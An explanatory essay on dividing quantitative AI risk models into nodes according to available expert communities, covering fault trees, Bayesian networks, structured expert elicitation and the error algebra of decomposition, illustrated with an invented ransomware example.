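# How finely to divide a risk model, given the experts available

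## What a risk model is and who supplies its numbers

A quantitative risk model estimates how often a harm is likely to happen and how large it would be. The modeler sets out the risk pathway, the sequence of events that leads from a hazard (a source of danger) to a harm. The modeler then divides the pathway into separate quantities, called nodes, and finds a number for each. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. A few research groups now do the same for advanced AI, and regulators have begun to ask for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls on developers to model systemic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

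Good data exist for only some of the nodes in an AI risk model. For the rest the modeler has to ask people, and different people know different things. Take a gang that attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The modeler wants the probability that an attack succeeds. One option is to put a single question, "Would this attack succeed?", to a generalist, such as a forecaster with a strong record across many subjects. Another is to put six narrower questions to six kinds of specialist:

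| Question | Who would know |
| --- | --- |
| Does the gang get into the network? | Incident responders, who investigate break-ins |
| Does its software run before security tools stop it? | Malware analysts |
| Does it obtain administrator rights? | Specialists in accounts and access control |
| Does it spread to the machines that matter? | Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack them |
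| Does it copy the company's data out? | Network monitoring analysts |
| Does it lock the files beyond easy recovery? | Backup and recovery engineers |

The six steps follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 broad tactics. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the catalog to build nine cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

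A model's granularity is how finely the modeler divides a pathway. Splitting replaces one node with several narrower ones, and merging does the reverse. Each row of the table belongs to a different expert community, a group of people who share training, evidence and vocabulary. The model has a boundary wherever one community's answer is used in a question that another community answers.

### The risk equation

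The success of an attack is only part of a risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

risk = (attempts per year) × (probability that an attempt completes the whole sequence) × (harm per completed attempt)

For deliberate misuse they divide the first term again, into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI could tempt new criminals into trying and let existing ones work faster. In an invented example, 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $10 million of expected harm a year. If an AI system raises the success probability to 8 percent and nothing else changes, expected harm rises to $16 million. The change in the node, from 5 to 8 percent, is the uplift,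 and the additional $6 million is the risk that AI adds.

In practice each node gets a range instead of a single figure. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from every range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. The modeler can then state the chance that annual damage exceeds some amount, and a regulator can compare that chance with a limit. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues' ranges cover only the experts' uncertainty about averages, so, as they acknowledge, their method probably understates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

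### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Most of the dividing happens inside the second term, the probability of the sequence. Modelers can lay out the sequence in several ways, including event trees and fault trees, which come from the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of these two methods to estimate how likely a complex engineered system is to fail catastrophically.

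To build an event tree, analysts start from an initiating event and draw a branch wherever something can succeed or fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one that begins when a developer releases, without adequate safeguards, a model that can design convincing phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away access). The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defenses detect the new method and, if they do not, whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. An outcome at the end of a path requires every event along that path (an AND combination), so the analyst multiplies the events' probabilities. If a gang gets into the network with probability 0.25, and gangs that get in run their software with probability 0.8, the probability of both is 0.25 × 0.8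 = 0.2. The gang fails to get in with probability 0.75, and gets in but doesn't run its software with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the three outcomes add up to 1.

Analysts build a fault tree by starting with the unwanted outcome and working back to its possible causes. They join the causes with AND gates, where every cause is necessary, and OR gates, where any one is enough. For example, a gang might be able to enter a careless company's network with a stolen password (probability 0.3) or through an unpatched software flaw (0.2). If the gang tries both methods, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. Adding the two probabilities would count the cases in which both work twice. If trying one method rules out the other, Murray and colleagues use a separate CHOICE gate; a gang that picks each method half the time then succeeds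 with probability 0.25. An OR gate covers only the routes that somebody thought to list. A forgotten third route with a probability of 0.1 would raise the 0.44 to about 0.5. Modelers can add a "leak" term for such omissions, though Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

A Bayesian network is a more general diagram, in which arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that feed it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend these networks for AI risk because they can represent shared causes and absorb new evidence. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and complete each of two steps with probability 0.8, while the unskilled half complete each step with probability 0.2. The probability that a gang completes both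 steps is 0.34, the average of 0.64 for skilled gangs and 0.04 for the rest. Multiplying the average success rates for the two steps, 0.5 × 0.5, gives only 0.25. A network with a "skill" node feeding both steps gives the correct figure. It can also be updated: once a gang has completed the first step, the probability that it is skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its chance of completing the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.68. But the tables grow quickly, and someone has to supply 32 probabilities for a yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no influences.

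### Why any division of a chain is valid

The 0.68 in that example is a conditional probability, the probability of an event given that stated earlier events have happened. By definition P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and applying the same step again and again to a pathway s made of steps s1 to sn gives the chain rule:

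P(s) = P(s1) × P(s2 | s1) × P(s3 | s1, s2) × … × P(sn | s1, …, sn−1)

Counting shows why the rule always works. Suppose 250 of 1,000 ransomware attempts get into the network. Of those 250, 200 run their software, 160 go on to obtain administrator rights, 100 spread, 80 copy the data out and 50 lock the files. The six conditional probabilities are 0.25, 0.8, 0.8, 0.625, 0.8 and 0.625. Their product is 0.05 because the intermediate counts cancel, leaving 50 out of 1,000. A modeler who merges the second, third and fourth steps into one node needs the fraction 100 out of 250, or 0.4, and still gets 0.05. Much coarser divisions are equally valid. Murray and colleagues contrast their own approach with a formula by Wisakanto and co-authors that has only three factors: the probability that a capability exists, that someone misuses it given that it exists, and that harm follows given the misuse.

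Probability theory does not determine how finely to divide a question. A direct estimate answers the whole question at once, while a recomposed estimate is one the modeler calculates from answers to the parts. If every answer is correct, the two estimates must agree. Real answers contain errors, and dividing the question can shrink or enlarge them, depending on who is answering and what evidence they have.

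The rule requires each expert to estimate the probability of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. The penetration tester in the table has to estimate how often gangs spread through a network *given* that they already hold administrator rights, and the gangs that get that far are better than average. In the example of the skilled and unskilled gangs, an expert who gave the all-gang average for the second step would lower the result from 0.34 to 0.25. Murray and colleagues therefore condition every step on the success of the earlier ones. They leave out other dependencies, such as the likelihood that better odds of success would attract more gangs, which ties the second term of the risk equation to the first.

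### Why the numbers come from people

In a field with long records, modelers would take most of these probabilities from past events. AI risk has few such records. The catastrophes that matter most have not happened, although the rarity of biological attacks does set an upper limit on the estimates for biology. Cyberattacks are common, but Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems* that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not normally record whether AI played a part. Baseline data on attacks without AI are also becoming harder to find, because criminals are adopting AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

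The records that do exist also go out of date quickly. In *Toward Risk Thresholds*, Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that the AI developer Anthropic uncovered in 2025. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month, directing the work himself. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations on its own. A success rate from the first kind of attack would have been a poor guide to the second.

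Tests of AI systems fill part of the gap. But a benchmark measures what a system can do on a fixed set of tasks, while the number required at a node is the probability that an attacker using that system succeeds against a real target. To get from one to the other, modelers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numbers, with their uncertainty, from people. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and then to estimate how likely the attacker would be to complete a given step with its help. They repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which gives each node a curve of uplift against capability.

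Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems* thought that good estimates require deep knowledge of both the domain and AI, which few people have. Some suggested generalist forecasters as a partial substitute, while others doubted that forecasters could judge very technical steps. Modelers have also begun to use language models prompted to act as experts. These cost far less than human experts, but they have the same kind of architecture as the systems whose risks they estimate.

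### What a structured elicitation asks for

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the questions alone and gives private estimates. The experts then see how their estimates compare and hold a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't need to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

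Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the form of the questions. For a quantity, including a percentage, the expert gives four numbers in order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. a confidence, between 50 and 100 percent, that the true value lies between the two bounds

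An incident responder might say that between 10 and 45 percent of attempts get into the network, with a best guess of 25 percent and 80 percent confidence in the range. The expert gives the bounds first, to consider the evidence for extreme values before settling on a best guess. The lowest confidence allowed is 50 percent, because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which people rarely believe. If an expert says 80 percent on ten similar questions, about eight of the ranges should contain the truth. For the probability of a single event, the guide omits the fourth question, about confidence, because confidence in a degree of belief is hard to express.

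The protocol does not define the best guess, which could be an average, a midpoint or the most likely value, and its designers did not intend the answers to produce a full probability distribution. Simulation needs a full distribution, so the modeler has to decide what the best guess means and tell the experts. Murray and colleagues treat it as the most likely value and fit a curve to it and the bounds.

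The protocol has done well where people could check the answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, on topics such as wind speeds and turtle strandings. Monitoring programs later reported the true values. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. For most of their nodes, AI risk modelers have no comparable measurements to check against.

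### What pulls each way

Murray and colleagues give reasons for and against dividing a model finely. A narrow node is more self-contained, so the expert has fewer things to weigh at once, and it can match a single benchmark. A model with many nodes also shows which step limits the attacker, and so where a defense or further research would do most good. But an expert who answers a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually end, including by routes that no modeler would list. Experts who answer narrow questions may each picture a different attack, so the product of their answers may not describe any attack. The workshop participants doubted that the available evidence justifies much detail, and worried that a fine model looks more accurate than it is. A finer model also takes more time. At five capability levels,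 one node requires five questions and six nodes require 30, while Hemming and colleagues, in their practical guide, advise at most 15 to 20 in a day of face-to-face work. The modeler must either keep one panel for longer or recruit a separate panel for each specialty. Murray and colleagues, who keep the same panel throughout, report that a single risk model can take up to a month of its members' part-time work.

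## Finding out which experts can answer which questions

Before drawing any nodes, the modeler should find out who could answer questions about them. To do this, the modeler lists the quantities that the risk equation might need, crosses out those that have good data, and writes beside each of the others the expert community that comes closest to knowing it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets out similar steps in a different order in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). Its assessors identify the parameters that need formal elicitation, word the question, describe the expertise it calls for, and then choose a panel. That order suits an assessor who already has a model, but a modeler who is still deciding how finely to divide a pathway has to consider expertise earlier, because the supply of experts may change the questions.

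For the ransomware gang, an illustrative table might look like this:

| Quantity | Who comes closest | What they have seen | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs attacking small companies in a year | Threat intelligence analysts, who track criminal groups | Gangs that advertise or name their victims | One community, with little feedback |
| Probability that an attempt gets into the network | Incident responders; operators of email filters and firewalls | Responders see break-ins, operators see blocked attempts | Two communities, half each |
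| Probability that a gang with administrator rights spreads to the machines that matter | Penetration testers | The outcome of each test, within days | One community |
| Harm per completed attack | Ransom negotiators; recovery engineers | Negotiators see payments, engineers see shutdowns | Two communities, half each |
| Change in the probability of spreading when the gang uses a current AI agent | Penetration testers; AI evaluators, who measure what AI systems can do | Testers know networks, evaluators know agents | Two communities, half each |
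| New gangs that a much more capable, unreleased AI agent would draw into crime | Nobody | Nothing comparable | No community |

Companies call incident responders after a gang has broken in, so responders see the successful attempts and few of the failed ones. A responder who gives a success rate is therefore guessing at the number of attempts.

### Four questions to ask of a community

Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step once they judge that an expert could estimate it (and that they have captured the ways AI could affect it). A modeler can check that judgment by talking to a few members of the community:

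1. Can they say what observation would settle the question?
2. Have they seen outcomes of this kind, and found out soon afterwards whether they had judged correctly?
3. Do they understand the conditions that the question states?
4. Do they all use its terms in the same way?

Experts can know a subject well without having observed the quantity a model needs. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes a Dutch model of how Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, spreads while factories process chickens. The experts didn't know enough to put numbers on the model's coefficients, so the analysts asked about other quantities that the experts knew well and worked backwards to the coefficients that would produce those answers. The same method works for a simple cyber model in which defenders have a constant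 chance per day of noticing an intruder. Few people could state that rate directly, but an incident responder might say that half of all intruders are still unnoticed after three days. The daily rate is then ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23, which implies that about 10 percent remain unnoticed after ten days. Rewording the question often takes less work than splitting the node.

The conditions are hardest to understand in questions about uplift, where Murray and colleagues encourage their experts to infer from one benchmark task what else an AI system could do. A penetration tester who has never worked with an AI agent knows how gangs spread through networks but can't make that inference.

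People in the same profession can interpret the same term differently. Suppose a gang sends 1,000 fraudulent emails to one company and one of them works. The success rate is 0.1 percent if an analyst counts every email as an attempt, and 100 percent if the analyst counts the whole campaign as one attempt. The modeler can detect such differences by giving several people the same short case descriptions and having each of them count the attempts separately. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* (2012), which concerns two flame retardants, the experts warned that differing interpretations of the questions may have affected the answers. They also wanted a box for "out of my expertise" or "I don't know", because the form offered only "very low confidence", and they considered this difference very important. Without that box, even people who lack the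 relevant expertise will give the modeler a number.

Murray and colleagues also tried a more direct check. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. He objected to the three false ones. They tested only one reviewer on a few numbers, but the check takes little effort and a modeler could repeat it with any community. Analysts can also ask experts questions whose answers the analysts already know, as in Cooke's method, one of the three protocols that EFSA describes.

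### When experience makes a good judge

The question about outcomes and feedback has the most research behind it. By the early 1990s, researchers on decision-making had repeatedly found flaws in experts' judgments, while cognitive scientists had found experts better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists had studied people in stable domains such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge of the domain, psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics. He thought earlier research had neglected the task.

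Shanteau found evidence of skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. He linked good performance to predictable outcomes, practice, good feedback and a subject that does not change while the expert examines it.

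Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar answer, although Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions quickly. They agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have been able to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal unit, for example, could recognize infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. In their view, long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, which is why experienced specialists did no better at it than newspaper readers.

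Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas an expert in an elicitation has time to think, documents to consult and colleagues to argue with. An expert who can reason from good records needs less personal experience. But those records also consist of past outcomes, and more time to think can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded.

Their other finding, that skill varies by task, matters even more for dividing a model. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. So the modeler has to match communities to questions one at a time, and "cybersecurity expert" is too broad a label for the table. *The Importance of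 the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation and found that accuracy differed much more between the two tasks than between the forecasters. If that holds for other fields, the choice of question matters more than the choice of person within a competent community.

Neither confidence nor reputation reliably shows which questions an expert can answer. Kahneman and Klein found that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, and that success at one task can make them overconfident at another. Engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and face consequences for their mistakes, are better at refusing questions outside their field. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets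 of questions. The experts largely agreed on who was best, but their rankings predicted the scores poorly.

In the ransomware table, penetration testers are well placed to answer their question because they try to spread through a client's network and know within days whether they succeeded, although their clients, unlike a gang's victims, have agreed to the test. Threat intelligence analysts are less well placed because they may never learn how many gangs they overlooked, and their work resembles that of the intelligence analysts on Shanteau's second list. The modeler can still use their estimate, but should expect the true number to fall outside their range more often than the analysts think.

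### One community, two communities or none

If one group of experts can answer the question, the modeler doesn't need to split the node to suit the available expertise. For example, penetration testers who have watched hundreds of attempts to spread through networks know how often the whole step succeeds, but they may never have tracked its parts separately.

Splitting an estimate helps when two groups of experts know different parts of the answer. Ransom negotiators might estimate that 40 percent of victims pay and that the average payment is $150,000, which comes to $60,000 per attack. Recovery engineers might estimate a ten-day shutdown at $14,000 a day, or $140,000. The total is $200,000 per attack, and neither group had to guess about the other's subject. The success rate of attempted break-ins can be split in a similar way. If responders count 250 break-ins in a year and filter operators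 count 750 blocked attempts, the rate is 250 out of 1,000, provided that both groups are describing the same companies.

An uplift node also has two halves, and the modeler has to separate what the AI agent can do from what follows when it does it. These halves aren't successive steps of the attack. AI evaluators might estimate that a current agent finds a workable route through 60 percent of networks. Penetration testers might estimate that a gang with a route spreads 80 percent of the time, and a gang without one 50 percent of the time. The probability of spreading with the agent is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Without the agent it was 0.625 in the earlier count of 1,000 attempts, so the uplift is 5.5 percentage points.

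Nobody has relevant experience with some quantities, and splitting them only moves the ignorance to a narrower node. For the last row of the table, the modeler could divide the number of new gangs into the number of groups able to try ransomware, the share that a better AI agent would persuade to try, and the share that would keep going. Suppose criminologists can supply the first and last of these, 10,000 groups and 10 percent. If the middle share could be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, the answer still runs from 1 new gang to 100. The split helps someone planning research by showing where the ignorance lies, but it leaves the hundredfold range as wide as before.

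Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable expert intuition suggest that asking more people won't narrow the range of estimates for the node. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues say that experts struggle to give informed judgments about AI risk without earlier data to calibrate on. Knol and colleagues call such cases "recognized ignorance" and suggest asking the experts instead to set out what nobody knows and how much it matters. The modeler can then run the model at several values of the node instead of presenting one range as knowledge, or wait for an experiment to supply some outcomes.

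### How few people know both fields

One way to avoid splitting an uplift node is to find people who understand both the attack and the AI system. Murray and colleagues look for them, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that such people are rare. The supply probably varies by field. Murray and colleagues expect the overlap in expertise to be smaller in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI. This is reasonable, but they don't give a count.

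If they are right, modelers in the two fields need to treat the same kind of node differently. A cyber modeler may find enough people who can estimate in a single step how much an AI agent helps a gang. A modeler of biological weapons is more likely to need to split the question into what the system can do and what follows from that, or to convene a panel in which biologists and AI evaluators discuss each question together. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of how AI systems behave to spread, so the shortage of experts may ease. A split that modelers need today because of that shortage may be unnecessary in a few years.

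### Borrowed dividing lines

Murray and colleagues prefer established taxonomies where they exist, so that other teams can use the same categories and repeat the work. For attackers, they suggest a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. For the steps of a cyberattack, many security professionals already use the list in MITRE ATT&CK. This helps with the fourth question above, because people who have learned the same catalog are more likely to mean the same thing by "initial access".

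ATT&CK's categories are attackers' goals, which modelers arrange roughly in the order of an attack, and they often don't match the boundaries between professions. A penetration tester typically steals passwords, obtains administrator rights, explores the network and spreads through it in a single job. ATT&CK has a separate tactic for each of these, so a modeler who copied its divisions would ask the same experts four questions about one job. The initial access tactic, by contrast, covers both tricking an employee and exploiting a software flaw, and the people who study fraud rarely study software flaws. Jackson and colleagues add that ATT&CK describes attacks by humans and lacks the causal structure to trace how an AI capability makes a step possible.

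Another framework they discuss, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), divides cyber risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. This division is much coarser than ATT&CK's, but it is closer to how expertise is divided in the ransomware table, where threat analysts know about gangs, penetration testers about networks, and negotiators and recovery engineers about losses. A modeler could start with FAIR's three parts and describe vulnerability in ATT&CK's terms, merging tactics that one community of experts covers and splitting those that need two.

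Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent of ATT&CK for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation, or for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. In biology, a modeler can still divide the model along the boundaries between established professions. Loss of control also has no historical analogues, so a modeler who listed its steps would find no community with experience of most of them.

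## When dividing a question improves the estimate

A modeler who knows which community could answer each narrower question still has to decide whether to divide the original one. Doing so replaces one large error with several smaller ones, which may or may not add up to less. Simple algebra gives the point at which the total error is the same either way.

### The break-even condition

Experts who estimate risk tend to be wrong by a factor, such as three times too high, so their errors are easiest to measure in logarithms. If gangs really make 1,000 attempts a year and an analyst estimates 3,000, the error is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the analyst estimates 333, the error is about −1.1.

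Suppose a direct estimate has an error variance of D in the logarithm. (The variance is the average squared error, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size of an error.) Instead of asking for the whole quantity, the modeler asks for n factors and multiplies the answers. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the error of the recomposed estimate is the sum of the n separate errors. If each has variance v, and any two have correlation r (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they always move together), the variance of the sum is

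n v + n(n − 1) r v = n v (1 + (n − 1) r)

The n variances supply the first term. The second comes from the pairs: there are n(n − 1) of them, counting each in both orders, and each adds r v. Splitting therefore helps only when

n v (1 + (n − 1) r) < D

Suppose an expert's direct estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5, a typical error of a factor of about 4.5, so D is 2.25. The modeler divides the question into four factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, a typical error of a factor of 1.8. If the four errors are independent, their variances add up to 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The standard deviation is then 1.2, a factor of 3.3, which is better than the direct estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.44 × 1.9 = 2.74 and the standard deviation is about 1.65, a factor of 5.2, which is worse than the direct estimate. The two methods break even when 1 + 3r = 2.25 ÷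 1.44, at a correlation r of about 0.19, so a modest correlation is enough to cancel the advantage of dividing the question, even though each factor is much easier to estimate than the whole.

Dividing a question into n parts improves on a direct estimate only if the error in each part is small enough. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of each must be below the direct estimate's divided by the square root of n, which is half the direct estimate's for four parts and about a third for ten. If the errors always move together, the standard deviation of each must be below the direct estimate's divided by n.

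Here r is the correlation between the experts' errors. Dependence between the events themselves is a separate problem that arises at the boundaries between expert groups. The formula also treats a probability like any other factor, which works best for small probabilities. Near 1, relative errors are small. An expert who says 0.9 when the truth is 0.95 is only about 5 percent off. Most of the error in a chain of steps therefore comes from the steps with low or poorly known success rates, and splitting a step that nearly always succeeds barely improves the estimate.

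According to *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), dividing a question helps when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts have smaller relative errors, and those errors are not strongly positively correlated. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives the random error of a recomposed probability estimate as a function of the characteristics of its component assessments. Because this result comes from a mathematical model of measurement error, it shows when splitting could help, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

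### Errors that point the same way

The formula covers random error but not bias, the part of an error that would remain after averaging many answers from the same expert. If ten factors are each 10 percent too high, their product is about 2.6 times the true value (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). If the errors were the same size but random in direction, most of them would cancel, and the result would typically be off by about 35 percent. On a log scale, random errors add n v to the mean squared error, but a bias of b in every factor adds n² b². Doubling the number of factors doubles the random term and quadruples the bias term.

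A panel might share a bias because its members have all read the same alarming industry report, or because they hesitate to give a probability close to 1. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an attacker completes each with probability 0.99, so the true chance of completing all ten is 0.90. An expert who considers every step "very likely" and writes 0.9 for each gets 0.35 for the whole attack. Each answer looks reasonable, so the mistake is hard to spot by checking one step at a time.

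### How far to keep dividing

In *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, Mosleh and Bier (1992) wrote that analysts once chose the number of parts largely by judgment. They argued that how finely analysts divide a question and how they recombine the answers can both change the estimate significantly, and that a poor choice can make it seriously inaccurate. A model that is too coarse ignores more detailed information, while one that is too fine adds parameter errors because every new node needs its own estimate.

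An invented example shows why there should be a best number of parts. Assume that an expert's error on each part has two components. One is ignorance of the subject, which shrinks in proportion as the question gets narrower. The other is a slip in turning an impression into a number, with a standard deviation of 0.3 however narrow the question is. Set the ignorance so that the direct estimate again has a standard deviation of 1.5:

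| Number of parts | Error of each part | Recomposed error, independent | Recomposed error, correlation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 2.03 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 1.53 | 4.38 |

When the errors are independent, dividing the question into five parts is best, and using a few more reduces accuracy only slightly. When the errors have a correlation of 0.3, three parts are best, six are only as accurate as the direct estimate, and ten are much worse. A modeler who doesn't know the correlation therefore loses less accuracy by using too few parts than by using too many.

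Some divisions average answers instead of multiplying them. Suppose 60 percent of small companies require a second code at login, and gangs succeed against 2 percent of those companies and 10 percent of the others. The analyst estimates the success rate separately for each kind of company, called a conditioning event, and weights each rate by how common that kind is. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percent. Errors change the result less than they do when answers are multiplied. If the 10 percent should have been 11, the total moves by 0.4 points, and if the share of companies was wrong by 10 points, it moves by 0.8.

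Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modeled how to choose conditioning events. When the estimated shares are reasonably precise, their results closely resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups and samples each one. Pollsters choose groups whose members resemble one another and differ from the members of other groups. Dividing companies by their login rules would help, unlike dividing them by the first letter of their name.

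In *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), Andradóttir and Bier had already objected that earlier analyses assumed each answer stays equally precise as the number of events grows. That is unreasonable and for some quantities mathematically impossible. For instance, 50 shares that must add up to 100 percent can't be wrong by an average of 10 points each. In practice the other answers become less precise, since experts have seen fewer examples of each category. An incident responder who has handled 100 break-ins has seen about two in each of 50 categories. Once Andradóttir and Bier allowed for such changes in precision, they found cases where splitting never helps, cases where it always helps, and cases where it helps only near the best number of events. The best number of categories for a question therefore depends on how quickly the answers get worse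 as the categories get smaller.

### Evidence that only a detailed model can use

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. An analyst working only from flight outcomes had a record of 23 flights without an accident, and would have judged the shuttle safer after each one. But engineers had found eroded O-rings on 6 of those flights. An analyst who modeled erosion as a separate node would have concluded that a substantial risk remained. If one erosion in ten leads to disaster, for example, the risk per flight is 6/23 × 0.1, or 2.6 percent, and safe landings with eroded seals give little reason to lower it.

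Splitting the question helped here because there were data on the intermediate step but not on the final one. Attacks on power grids could be similar. A modeler may find dozens of attacks in which intruders got into the network before defenders stopped them, but no completed attack of the kind being modeled. A model with a single node for "the attack succeeds" would count all of those intrusions only as failures.

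Aggregation error is the difference between the results of a coarse analysis and a detailed one. Azaiez (2009), in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*, argues that it is almost unavoidable because the two agree only under very restrictive conditions. He imagines a consulting firm where four experts examine each request in turn and any of them can reject it. The firm starts with a rough estimate of how often each expert accepts and updates it with experience. It then accepts two of six requests. An analyst who knows only those totals estimates a 22.4 percent chance that the next request will be accepted. With a record of who rejected each request, the estimate could be anywhere from 19.1 to 26.7 percent, depending on which experts rejected the other four.

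The range comes from how much the firm knew about each expert beforehand. It knew so little about the third expert that it started from an acceptance rate of 1/2, with the weight of only two past decisions. If that expert made all four rejections, the rate falls to 3/8. The updated rates for the four experts are 10/12, 11/12, 3/8 and 4/6, and their product is 19.1 percent. If the fourth expert made all the rejections, the product is 26.7 percent. A firm that drops every request with a chance below 25 percent would drop the next one in the first case and examine it in the second. If it had only the totals, it would drop the request in both cases. At a cutoff of 40 percent it would always drop the request, so paying for the detail would waste money.

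### What a list of routes leaves out

A detailed model can also omit routes that an expert's direct estimate takes in. The leak term allows for them: it is the probability that the event happens in some way that is not on the list. For a node with two listed routes and a leak of λ, the calculation is

P = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the earlier example of a careless company, a stolen password worked with probability 0.3 and a software flaw with 0.2, which gave 0.44 without a leak. Past cases can suggest a value for λ. Suppose incident records show that one successful break-in in eight used only an unlisted route. The listed routes then account for seven-eighths of the total probability, so the total is 0.44 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.50, and λ is about 0.11. A leak estimated this way covers only routes that attackers have already used, so the modeler has only judgment to rely on for routes that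 a new AI system makes practical for the first time.

Omissions from a chain of steps can make the estimate too high or too low. If the modeler forgets a step that attackers must complete, the estimate is too high. If attackers can skip a step that the model requires, it is too low. Some gangs now steal a company's data and demand money without locking any files, and a model that ends with locked files counts these attacks as failures. The modeler can add a separate pathway for "any other sequence" and ask someone to estimate its probability directly.

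People judge such leftover categories badly. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start. Some saw a version with several major causes removed. This group should have moved the probability of the missing causes into the branch for "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general theory around such results, in which people judge the description of an event instead of the event itself. Naming the parts of a category raises its estimated probability, which is called the unpacking effect. For example, people give a higher total probability for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes than for death from "natural causes".

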